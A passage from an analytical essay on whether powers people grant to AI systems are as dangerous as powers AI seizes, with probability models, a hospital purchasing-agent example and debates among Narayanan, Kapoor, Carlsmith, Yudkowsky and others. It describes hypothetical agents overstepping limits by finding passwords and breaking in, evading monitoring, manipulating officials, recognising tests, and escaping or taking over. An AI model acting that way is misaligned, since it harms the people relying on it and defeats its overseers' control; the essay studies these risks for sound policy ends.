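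In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 restatement of their position, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". For example, a better-designed AI still needs somebody's permission to trade shares or run a hospital ward. The quotation combines a description with a recommendation, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are prescribing as much as predicting. A critic can show that a bank failed to limit an agent's access without showing that the bank couldn't have limited it.

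### Whether institutions get the chance to refuse

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at cautious adopters, although the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a tool for predicting sepsis has many chances to refuse it, because it must hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff. It has no such chance when a doctor types a treatment plan into ChatGPT and asks what she has missed. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

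Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. About 12 per cent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. They add that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage careless use.

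The two surveys probably counted different things, and neither measured how often the advice changed a patient's treatment. But the AI Futures Project makes a good point about who decides. If each doctor decides for herself, the hospital's board can block the website on the hospital's computers but not on her phone, and it may not know she uses it.

An institution may also take a power back and soon return it. In 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then redeployed it. According to the AI Futures Project, millions of people kept treating it as an authority on factual questions.

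The idea that systems earn access by proving themselves also assumes that good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones, which may not hold if a system can recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and that advances in AI also make deception easier to detect, which offers some reassurance, but only if detection keeps up with deception.

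The AI Futures Project agrees that access controls are valuable while AI systems are roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they would hold against much more capable systems. A good password, for example, protects against ordinary criminals but not against Mossad. Intelligence agencies face opponents like Mossad, so they don't rely on computer security alone and also worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

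Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI can't remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. But an outside limit is often a clerk or an official who has to say no, and an AI might persuade that person to say yes. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their view depends on something like this prediction, and probably on more, because an official who grants an agent extra access usually thinks she is acting in her own interests, as the wholesaler's manager did. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

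### Four questions about a refusal

Anyone who claims that humans could have refused to grant an AI system a power also has to say which humans could have refused, until when, what they would have lost by refusing, and whether their refusal would have kept the power from the system.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than the ability to withhold or retract an affordance. Control in this sense is always relative to a party and a level. One group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it, and a person can lose control of a detail while keeping control of what matters to her. A person can also control a detail without controlling what matters, as when a farmer has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook.

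They also argue that a party is in control only if it can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. The wholesaler's on-call engineer could decide and intervene, but without an alarm she couldn't sense what was happening.

The four questions are easy to answer for the agent's internet connection. The manager could have refused it on Tuesday without losing much, and the agent would have stayed offline as long as nobody else connected it. The doctor with the chatbot can also refuse whenever she likes, and she loses only a second opinion. But her refusal may not keep the chatbot out of her patient's treatment, because she controls only how she reaches her own recommendation, and the patient decides what to do with it. The AI Futures Project notes that people on Reddit already advise one another to skip the doctor and ask ChatGPT directly.

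### Five suppliers

The last question is the hardest for the view that humans can always refuse, because several suppliers may be able to grant the same power. Suppose an agent needs to rent computers to run copies of itself, and any of five companies could supply them. Each company refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one supplies the computers is about 0.41.

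No company controls whether the agent gets the computers, although each fully controls its own grant. A company that makes sure it will always refuse lowers the chance that the agent gets them only from 0.41 to 0.34. The table shows how the result depends on the arrangement, assuming that every refusal still has a probability of 0.9 and that separate decisions are independent.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance that the agent gets what it needs |
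|---|---|
| Five suppliers, any one of which is enough | 0.41 |
| Twenty suppliers, any one of which is enough | 0.88 |
| Five suppliers that follow one joint decision | 0.10 |
| Five different powers, each with only one supplier | 0.00001 |
| Five different powers, each with five possible suppliers | 0.01 |

The fourth row shows the sceptics' case at its strongest. An AI that tried to take over the world would presumably need several powers, such as money, computers and willing helpers. If each power had only one possible supplier, a single refusal would stop the AI, and it would get everything it needed in only about one in 100,000 attempts. With five possible suppliers for each power, it would get everything it needed more than a thousand times as often.

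Repeated requests over time can have the same effect as extra suppliers. If a single company receives a new request every month and refuses each one with probability 0.9, the chance that it agrees at least once within a year is 0.72.

Real suppliers don't decide independently. A safety warning might make all five more careful, and a price war might make them all less careful. Even if each still refuses nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one agrees could be anywhere from 0.1, if all five always make the same decision, to 0.5, if no two ever agree to supply at the same time.

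### Refusing alone and refusing together

Companies may find it hard to agree to refuse AI systems a power, because each can win customers by granting it when the others refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an old problem that regulation has solved before. American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies all neglected safety while other people bore the costs. They argue that the race to cut back on safety ended once regulation made the companies bear those costs themselves.

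Caution even seems to have been good for business in self-driving cars. Waymo expanded conservatively and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records helped determine how they fared. They admit that social media went differently. TikTok put pressure on its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. One difference is that investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, whereas researchers still disagree about which social harms the algorithms cause.

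A company therefore has the strongest reason to refuse a dangerous power when the harm is visible and the company itself will suffer it. Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to governments. They see no clear reason for countries to race each other into careless deployment, because most of the accidents would happen at home, as with nuclear power. But they leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that the military is central to arms races, and mentions US Defense Department contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers in 2025. The omission seems serious in an argument about what people can refuse, since a government that expects to lose a war without AI will find it especially hard to refuse.

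Most restraint by AI developers is still voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law. Each company can rewrite its own voluntary plan, so the plans are closer to separate refusals than to a joint decision.

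Governments could also try to stop powerful models from spreading. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), on how far AI is a normal technology, Thompson worries that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and he thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, while the methods for building AI are well known. They add that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting closed models might delay the spread of these abilities by a few months at most. They also think relying on a single chokepoint is dangerous, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy.

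This reply raises a problem for their own view. If nobody can stop capable models from spreading, somebody will probably connect one to the internet and give it money, however careful everyone else is. Kapoor and Narayanan would put more of the refusals closer to the potential victims. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders, and an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Such measures do some good even if others don't take them, because a hospital that secures its network protects itself whatever other hospitals do. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that the US government is not known for its competence at the legislating, funding and coordination that better defences would require.

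The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading control more widely makes it easier to respond to an emergency. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. By the arithmetic above, a few large banks are better, as long as they can be relied on to refuse. If they can't, everyone who depends on them is exposed at once, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan prefer many separate defences.

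### Taking a power back

In one respect, taking back a power is harder than refusing to grant it, because people may have come to depend on it. When they haven't, taking it back can be simple. If the wholesaler revokes its agent's credentials on Saturday, a clerk can go back to downloading the prices on Monday. When Cruise lost its licence, its passengers could presumably travel some other way.

Suppose a group of twelve hospitals uses one AI service to assign beds, schedule operations and check drug doses. In the first month, the old systems are still running, so the IT director can revoke the service's access with only an afternoon of disruption. Three years later, the hospitals have shut down the old systems, and the pharmacists who used to check doses by hand have left. The director still has the authority to revoke access and could do it in a minute, but patients might die if she did.

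Strictly speaking, she still has control, but using it would now have worse consequences. She has a much better reason to hesitate than a company that only wants to protect its revenue. Suppose she learns that the service recommends a dangerous dose once in every 50,000 prescriptions. It might be safer to leave it running until the hospitals can replace it, even though she would never have approved it if she had known about the error at the start. The operators of an electricity grid could have even less freedom to switch off an AI system, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment.

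Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control of what they care about through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. If the director suddenly shut the service down, for example, the hospitals could lose control of their patients' care even though she had full control over the AI.

Hospitals can prepare for this. Among other safeguards, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend keeping spare versions of critical components and designing systems to default to a safe state when they fail. The hospital group could, for instance, have pharmacists check a share of the doses by hand every week, so that somebody still knows how. This would cost money each year and seem wasteful while the service worked well, so a manager under pressure to save might well cut it. She might then be indirectly to blame if nobody could later switch the service off safely.

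Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in work where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give institutions time to prepare. They cite air traffic control as an example of how slowly institutions change. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising. But the example also suggests that powers granted to AI will be hard to take back, because an institution that struggles to replace equipment everyone knows is outdated may struggle just as much to replace an AI service that has turned out badly.

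The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting is riskier because dependence on AI can grow in the meantime.

### When every handover makes sense

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry about dependence from single services to whole societies. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI seized power or planned to. People would hand over one task after another, and each handover would make sense to whoever made it.

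Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people's work. About 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. A customer can buy coffee because other people earn a living by growing, transporting and serving it, and she can pay for it because she earns a living too.

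Suppose the wholesaler lets an AI agent handle its purchasing, then also its choice of suppliers, and later its hiring. Each step saves money, and if the wholesaler holds back, a rival can undercut it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out. AI can work without rest, and companies can copy it far more cheaply than they can train a person. Employing people also means paying minimum wages and social security contributions and following safety rules, while AI systems have few comparable costs. As wages make up less of the economy, people have less influence through what they buy and by striking. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI profits also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

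People might try to use the state to protect their economic position. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, making it easier to replace more. Both companies and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make redundant, and those skills may be gone by the time anyone wants the work back. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible. In the milder version, people stay comfortable, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have little say over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

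In this story almost everyone can refuse something. A company can keep its human buyers, and a voter can support candidates who want to slow the change. But a company that refuses may lose its customers, and a rival will probably use AI anyway.

Each step in the argument is plausible, but the likelihood of the whole sequence is much less clear. Bales had cautioned the year before, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, that more work was needed to show that radical disempowerment is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a related idea, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" existential risk, in which many smaller harms from AI add up to a catastrophe. They agree that gradual social harms could be extremely serious, and worry about them more than about a sudden takeover, but doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence.

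Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about work also conflict with *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect more and more jobs to consist of instructing and overseeing AI systems, much as factory jobs came to consist of monitoring machines. If so, the economy will still need people, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never progress far. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI may outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, and that it will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee closely.

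The two sides agree that a company whose staff approve every AI decision is likely to lose to one whose staff don't. They disagree about whether companies can keep looser forms of control, such as audits and alarms, and still compete. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good for business. That is reasonable when the mistakes are crashed cars or missing payments. The argument is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because the wholesaler might replace its buyers with agents that do the job well. Auditors would find nothing wrong, but the buyers would still have lost their wages and the power to strike.

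## The view that granted and seized powers are equally dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit the powers that people grant to AI systems. Some of the writers they disagree with think a power is about as dangerous whether or not people granted it. If a system with bad goals controls a bank account, it can spend the money in the same ways whether the system's owner opened the account for it or it hacked in. On this view, an estimate of the danger should depend on which powers a system has and how it is likely to use them, and can ignore how it got them.

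### The argument

Suppose a company runs two copies of the same agent, one in Leeds and one in York. On Monday the administrator in Leeds gives her agent the password to the customer database. The administrator in York refuses to give his agent the password, and that night the agent finds it in a shared folder and logs in. The copies are identical, so the Leeds agent would also have looked for the password if its administrator had refused. By Tuesday morning both agents can alter the same records, and they have the same skill and goals. It is hard to see why a customer should fear one more than the other.

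The general argument runs as follows:

1. What an AI system does next depends on its motives, its capabilities and its present situation, including the affordances it holds.
2. The way it obtained an affordance can affect what it does next only by having changed something about the system or its situation.
3. So two systems with the same motives and capabilities, in the same situation, are equally dangerous, even if people granted one of them an affordance that the other seized.

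Blame doesn't affect the danger. The Leeds administrator may have been careless, or her boss may have threatened to sack her unless she handed over the password. The customers face the same risk on Tuesday in either case.

Step 2 is hard to deny, but the conclusion may be less useful than it looks, because a real seizure rarely leaves everything else the same. Once somebody in York notices the break-in, he will change the password, and he will have learned something about the agent.

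### Authorised and unauthorised routes in Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, mixes the two routes freely. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation he co-founded.) To illustrate the first critical try, he gives five examples of an AI operating at a dangerous level of intelligence:

- It can build a nanosystem, meaning machinery with molecule-sized parts, and people have told it to go ahead.
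- It can design a nanosystem, and it can also get onto the internet without permission and hire somebody to assemble the ingredients.
- It can get onto the internet without permission and build a smarter AI on the computers it hacks.
- It can manipulate people as if they were machines, and it has some two-way channel to them, whether or not anyone authorised the channel.
- It can improve itself until it is able to manipulate people like this, or to break out and hire a helper.

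Yudkowsky thinks an unaligned AI would kill everyone in all five cases, so for his purposes it doesn't matter how the AI got its powers.

He also thinks a sufficiently capable system could start from almost any affordance. In his usual illustration, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins. It then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory. The AI needs little more than a way to send messages, because the companies and the helper supply the rest without knowing whom they are dealing with. Most of what it gains therefore comes from grants it obtained by deception.

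He also doesn't expect everyone to keep their systems confined. A system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop another developer from building a dangerous one. His example is a sponge, which is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent a less careful company from destroying the world six months later.

All five examples describe an AI that is already smart enough to do something fatal, so they support the claim that both routes could be fatal but don't show how likely either is. An AI without permission to build a nanosystem must be able to break out and find a helper as well as build one, so granting permission can make a less capable system dangerous. If capabilities rise gradually, the authorised route will become fatal first, and refusing permission would at least gain some time. Yudkowsky might reply that it would gain nothing more. He says that an agreement among powerful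 actors not to build such systems would only gain time, because weaker actors would eventually catch up unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

### The position a system is in

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith also ignores how an AI gains power. He ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, which generals might give an AI by putting it in charge of their armies, or which the AI might gain after escaping from a laboratory.

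In later work, Carlsmith separates two ways of keeping an AI safe. *Option control* means shaping what the AI is able to do, and *motivation control* means shaping what it wants. He uses the term "vulnerability to motivations" for cases where people have stopped trying to block every dangerous option and rely, at least in part, on the AI not wanting to use the ones that remain. For instance, a developer may know that its AI could hack through the security measures and escape, and count on the AI not wanting to. The developer is already vulnerable, even though it has never agreed to let the AI out.

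In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith places cases on a spectrum according to how much of their power rogue AIs seized rather than already had. At one end, a laboratory keeps an AI under high security and uses it only for safety tests, but the AI escapes and takes over. At the other end, people have voluntarily handed AIs nearly all the work of companies, courts and armies, and the AIs then stop doing what people intended. Carlsmith counts both as a loss of control.

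He would not call it a loss of control if the AIs had kept behaving as intended, however much power people had given them. He says it might still turn out badly, but he thinks writers on alignment have too often confused the problem of stopping AIs from seeking power in ways nobody intended with the problem of making sure things go well when AIs hold power. Someone who thinks granted and seized powers are equally dangerous can agree with him, because in these cases the AIs' behavior once they are in charge is what separates a loss of control from a voluntary handover.

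Stix and colleagues compare their "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has dangerous access or could still get it, to sitting on a powder keg. On this view, the access is equally dangerous whether it was granted or seized, but something still has to light the keg. They suggest two possible triggers. One is misalignment, and the other is a "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working properly although nothing is wrong with its goals, as when early language models gave bizarre answers about certain very rare strings of letters.

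Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice". If the chance of disaster were 5 per cent each year, the total chance over ten years would be about 40 per cent. The total depends heavily on whether the yearly chance stays the same. If people learned enough to halve it every year, the total would never quite reach 10 per cent.

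Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the raw power it would confer, and that whether a "rogue" system escapes control is secondary. ASI would also make dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. If he is right, estimates of the danger have to include obedient systems with reckless or malicious owners.

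### A simple model

The equal-danger view may seem to imply that refusing to grant powers is pointless. A small model shows why it doesn't. Consider one affordance, such as an internet connection, and let

- *g* be the chance that somebody grants it to the system,
- *s* be the chance that the system seizes it if nobody does, and
- *h* be the chance that the system does serious harm once it holds it.

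The system can get the affordance in two ways. Somebody grants it, with probability *g*, or nobody does and the system seizes it, with probability (1 − *g*)*s*. Adding these gives the chance that the system ends up with the affordance, and multiplying by *h* gives the risk:

risk = *h*[*g* + (1 − *g*)*s*]

The same *h* applies to both routes, as the equal-danger view requires. Blame is not part of the calculation, so a careless grant and a coerced one add the same amount to *g*. If there are several suppliers, *g* is the chance that at least one of them says yes, which was 0.41 in the earlier example of five companies renting out computers.

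Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.05. With these values, we can easily see how much the result depends on *s*.

| Chance of seizure without a grant | Risk with *g* = 0.8 | Risk if nobody grants it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 8% |

The initial risk is much the same in both rows. Ending grants removes most of it when seizure is unlikely, but hardly any when seizure is likely. In general, ending grants lowers the risk by *hg*(1 − *s*), so refusal achieves nothing if the system is certain to seize whatever people withhold. Granted and seized affordances can therefore be equally harmful once a system holds them, but how much a refusal lowers the risk still depends on how likely the system is to seize what it is refused.

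Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the defenders of refusal is probably about *s*. Someone who thinks a superintelligent AI could get around any human barrier will put *s* close to 1 for such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect barriers to hold much better. They could agree with Yudkowsky that a system is as dangerous with a stolen password as with one its owner gave it, and still think that refusing to give it the password is well worth doing.

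Stix and colleagues think access controls can limit the risk now and in the near future, but may stop working later. In the model's terms, they expect both chances to rise. Businesses and armies will have more to gain from giving capable systems broad access, which raises *g*. More advanced systems may also find ways around the controls, which raises *s*, or persuade people to remove them, which also raises *g*.

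The chance of seizing one affordance also depends on which others the system already has. Bales describes the worry that AI systems could use the power people have handed them to seize more. Suppose an agent has an 82 per cent chance of getting an internet connection, as in the first row of the table. If it is online, it has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into the company's payment account, and if it isn't, a 2 per cent chance. Its overall chance of breaking in is about 25 per cent. If nobody grants the connection, its chance of being online falls to 10 per cent, and its chance of breaking into the account falls to about 5 per cent, even though the account is no more secure.

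### What a seizure reveals about motives

The model assumes that a system is equally likely to do harm however it got the affordance. One reason to doubt this is that only certain kinds of system would seize one. Carlsmith argues that an AI considering going rogue has to weigh what it would gain against what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to fail, and how bad failure would be. It also has to compare all this with the best it could do by behaving. He gives the example of an employee thinking of hacking into her company's payment system to steal money. Her conscience, fear of getting caught, or being happy enough with her job may stop her. If her manager gives her the password, she faces fewer obstacles, but most people with a password don't steal, whereas someone who has hacked in has already shown that these obstacles didn't stop her.

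Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems have bad motives and the other 900 have good ones. Given a certain affordance, 41 per cent of the badly motivated systems do serious harm, and 1 per cent of the well-motivated ones do so by mistake. If people grant the affordance to all 1,000, then 41 + 9 = 50 of them do serious harm, which is 5 per cent, the same *h* as before.

Now suppose that people refuse all of them. Fifty-five of the badly motivated systems seize the affordance anyway. So do 45 of the well motivated ones, perhaps because they are too eager to finish their tasks. That makes 100 seizures, so *s* is 0.1. About 23 of these 100 systems do harm, nearly all of them badly motivated. The simple model predicts only 5, because it assumes that systems that seize the affordance are no worse than the rest.

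Refusal in this example prevents more than half of the harm, which is worthwhile but far less than the simple model predicts. It reduces mistakes from nine to less than one on average, but the number of systems that do harm from bad motives falls only from 41 to about 23. If real systems resemble this example, withholding affordances will protect people better against what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunctions than against misalignment, because a system that merely breaks down has no particular reason to seize what people have refused it.

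All of this is consistent with the equal-danger view, which is only that how a system gets its powers makes no difference to the danger once its motives are fixed. In the example, a badly motivated system is just as likely to do harm with powers it was granted as with powers it seized, and the seizure is evidence that the system was already dangerous.

The same evidence applies to systems that have seized nothing. When the company learns what its agent did in York, it should become equally worried about the agent in Leeds. The Leeds agent has done nothing wrong, but only because somebody gave it the password first. A manager who shuts down only the systems that have broken rules would shut down the York agent and leave an identical one running.

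How much a seizure reveals about an AI system depends on why the system did it. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in advanced models, treats power-seeking as a propensity, distinct from capability. It counts actions as power-seeking when they are unrelated to accomplishing the goal a human has set. If an agent breaks through a login to reach prices it was told to collect, that wouldn't count, because the action serves the goal. Creating a spare administrator account that the task doesn't require would count, and it is much stronger evidence of bad motives. But breaking through the login still suggests that the agent will ignore inconvenient limits, which can be dangerous even if it isn't seeking power.

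An AI system's good behaviour after it is granted powers is weaker evidence than it may seem that it won't seize more. The system may have no reason to seize anything because it already has what it needs, or it may expect people to catch it and be waiting for a better chance.

### Monitoring a grant

People usually know about the access they have granted, so they can watch how a system uses it. They might keep a record of every login, cap the size of payments, or have an alarm go off when an agent edits a record. If a grant comes with precautions like these and a seizure doesn't, the same system may be less likely to do harm by the granted route. The model then needs two chances of harm, *h*₁ for granted access and *h*₂ for seized access:

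risk = *gh*₁ + (1 − *g*)*sh*₂

Suppose monitoring cuts *h*₁ from 0.05 to 0.02, while *h*₂ stays at 0.05 and *g* at 0.8. If *s* is 0.1, ending grants lowers the risk from 0.017 to 0.005. If *s* is 0.9, ending grants raises it from 0.025 to 0.045, because systems that would have used a monitored connection now use an unmonitored one. In this example, ending grants raises the risk whenever *s* is above 0.4.

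This could not happen if the two routes were equally dangerous for each system, because refusing would then sometimes prevent harm and never cause any. But the advantage of a monitored grant is easy to exaggerate, since a system that wants to avoid scrutiny could accept the monitored connection and seize another one as well. Some grants also make monitoring harder. Stix and colleagues point out that a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer knowing. Carlsmith notes that AIs could sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if they were already doing most of the security work.

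A defender of equal danger can reply that the argument compares only systems in the same situation, and that a monitored connection and an unmonitored one are different situations. This is correct, but if every difference between a grant and a seizure counts as a difference in the situation, the view can never be wrong and no longer helps anyone estimate the risk. Estimating the risk requires knowing how dangerous granted and seized access actually are, and the two figures may well differ. Defenders can therefore accept the effect of monitoring if they give up the claim that the same value of *h* applies to both routes.

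### Which misuse people notice first

The same reply can be made about how soon people notice that something is wrong, although here it is less clear whether granted or seized power is worse. A seizure may be easier to spot. A login from an account that shouldn't exist looks suspicious immediately, whereas a fraudulent payment from an agent that makes 200 legitimate ones a day may go unnoticed until the end of the month. But people don't usually look for access they don't know about, and a system that has broken in has good reason to delete the evidence.

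Noticing quickly matters most when the harm builds up over time. If an agent corrupts 1,000 records an hour, people who notice after two hours will find 2,000 bad records, but after three days they will find 72,000. If the agent needs only a single action, such as emptying an account, it may not matter much whether people notice that afternoon or the following week. Seizures are probably easier to notice for some affordances than for others, so there is no obvious reason to make *h* higher for one route for every affordance.

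### Powers that depend on recognition

The view fits some powers less well, because they exist only while other people recognise them. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who hands control of his army to an AI general. If the general invades a neighbouring country because the dictator wanted it to, it hasn't gone rogue, but if it refuses to give the army back, it has. An AI that had only broken into the army's radio network would not have the general's power, because soldiers obey a general when they believe that somebody with authority appointed it.

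A defender could answer that an AI that forged its own appointment would have the same power as a real appointee for as long as the soldiers believed the forgery. This seems right, but the soldiers might discover the forgery by telephoning the palace. If the two AIs had the same motives and capabilities, the one that the dictator appointed would probably be more dangerous, because its power would be likely to last longer. Granted authority to sign contracts or approve loans may also last longer than seized authority, which a bank or a court can cancel once it discovers that nobody granted it.

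A power that people agreed to give an AI system might also become objectionable, apart from how dangerous it is. Bales discusses a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they agreed to it and it serves their interests. Bales calls illegitimate power over people domination, and on the definition he uses, it can exist even if nobody ever exercises the power. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests that one factor is whether its holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them. People can agree to give an AI system power while they can still overrule it, and find later that they no longer can. By this test, the system might then dominate them although it had seized nothing.

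## The view that the distinction shows where policy can act

The company with agents in Leeds and York needed different measures in the two offices. A rule against giving agents the password to the customer database would have stopped the Leeds administrator from granting it. The York administrator refused to grant it even without such a rule, but his agent found the password in a shared folder. To prevent that, the company needed safer password storage, an alarm for unusual logins, or a less capable agent. The Leeds office would have needed the same measures once its administrator refused.

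On this view, distinguishing granted powers from seized ones is useful in practice even if both are equally dangerous. A grant passes through a *control point*, a decision at which an identifiable party can withhold the power or take it back. A law, contract or company policy can name that party and set its obligations. Seizure involves no decision to let the system have the power, so people have to address it through security, detection or limits on the system's capabilities.

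Lawmakers can still regulate seizure by requiring a hospital to secure its passwords or a developer to test whether its model breaks into systems. These rules also address identifiable people, but they have to cover far more than rules about granted powers do. A rule such as "No agent may change a payee's bank details" concerns one act by one department, and an inspector could check it in ten minutes. A duty to keep intruders out covers every possible way in, including some that nobody has thought of, and a hospital can comply fully and still suffer a break-in.

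### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues offer the fullest version of this approach. They would prefer to base safeguards on what a system can do and tends to do. But researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, and how much of each would be dangerous. Companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. A hospital can decide whether an agent should have a bank account without settling these questions.

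They therefore propose to work on three things outside the system: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is the environment the system works in together with what it is used for. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army works in the same environment as one that helps to select targets, but only the second has a high-stakes context. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm, and if complexity or lack of time would let one failure set off others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

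They recommend these steps:

- For the deployment context, decide whether it is high-stakes. Then look for failures that could spread to other systems, by working through what might go wrong and by having people attack the system on purpose.
- For each affordance, ask whether the task requires it. If it does, list everything the system could do with it, including harmful things, and use permissions to rule out as much of the harm as possible.
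- For each permission, give the system only the minimum it needs, and weigh the benefits against the oversight that people would lose.

Anyone granting an affordance or a permission should also allow for the chance that a future system will manipulate people into giving it more. Stix and colleagues want deployers to repeat the whole analysis at set intervals and whenever the risks change. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of their work, urges governments to make this analysis a standard part of AI risk assessment, especially for critical infrastructure, defence and AI research.

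The *International AI Safety Report 2026* derives a similar list (criticality, access and permissions) from what a loss of control would require. A system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, but a customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity.

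Criticality differs from the other factors because people can limit it only by choosing which work an agent does. A hospital can add or remove an agent's access one login at a time, but it can't make itself less important to its patients. It can only keep the agent out of the work where a mistake would matter most.

### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to buy gloves, syringes and drugs. (The companies that sell these things are called "vendors" here, because "supplier" means whoever provides an affordance.) The EU's cybersecurity rules treat health as a highly critical sector, but how critical the context is also depends on what the agent buys, since a late delivery of anaesthetic stops surgery and late printer paper is only a nuisance.

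Failures could also spread. If twenty hospitals run the same agent and every copy doubles its order when it reads about a shortage, their vendors could run out in an afternoon, even if each order looks sensible to the hospital that placed it.

The table shows one way the hospital might have arranged the agent's affordances.

| Affordance | Supplier | Who could withhold it, and when | What retraction achieves | Another way to get it |
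|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stock records | IT department | The IT manager, before she connects the agent | Ends access in minutes; staff go back to sending a spreadsheet | A nurse pastes the figures into a message |
| Email | IT department | The IT manager, when she sets up the mailbox | Ends access in minutes, but doesn't recall messages already sent | A free webmail account, if the agent can reach the web |
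| Ordering goods | Purchasing manager and each vendor | The purchasing manager, before she registers the agent; a vendor, when it opens the account | Stops new orders; vendors may take back unopened goods | A vendor that accepts orders by email |
| Paying invoices | Finance director and bank | The finance director, when he signs the bank's form; the bank, when it accepts the agent as a user | Stops new payments, but completed ones may be lost | A stolen login, or a clerk who pays a false invoice |
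| Changing vendors' bank details | Finance director | The finance director, when he sets the agent's role in the accounts system | Stops new changes; staff can undo old ones, but not payments already made | A clerk who believes a forged letter |

The hospital and the bank can each refuse to let the agent pay invoices, but the bank may be more useful to a regulator because a country may have hundreds of hospitals and only a handful of banks that serve them. A rule aimed at the bank can be worthwhile even if the bank has done nothing wrong.

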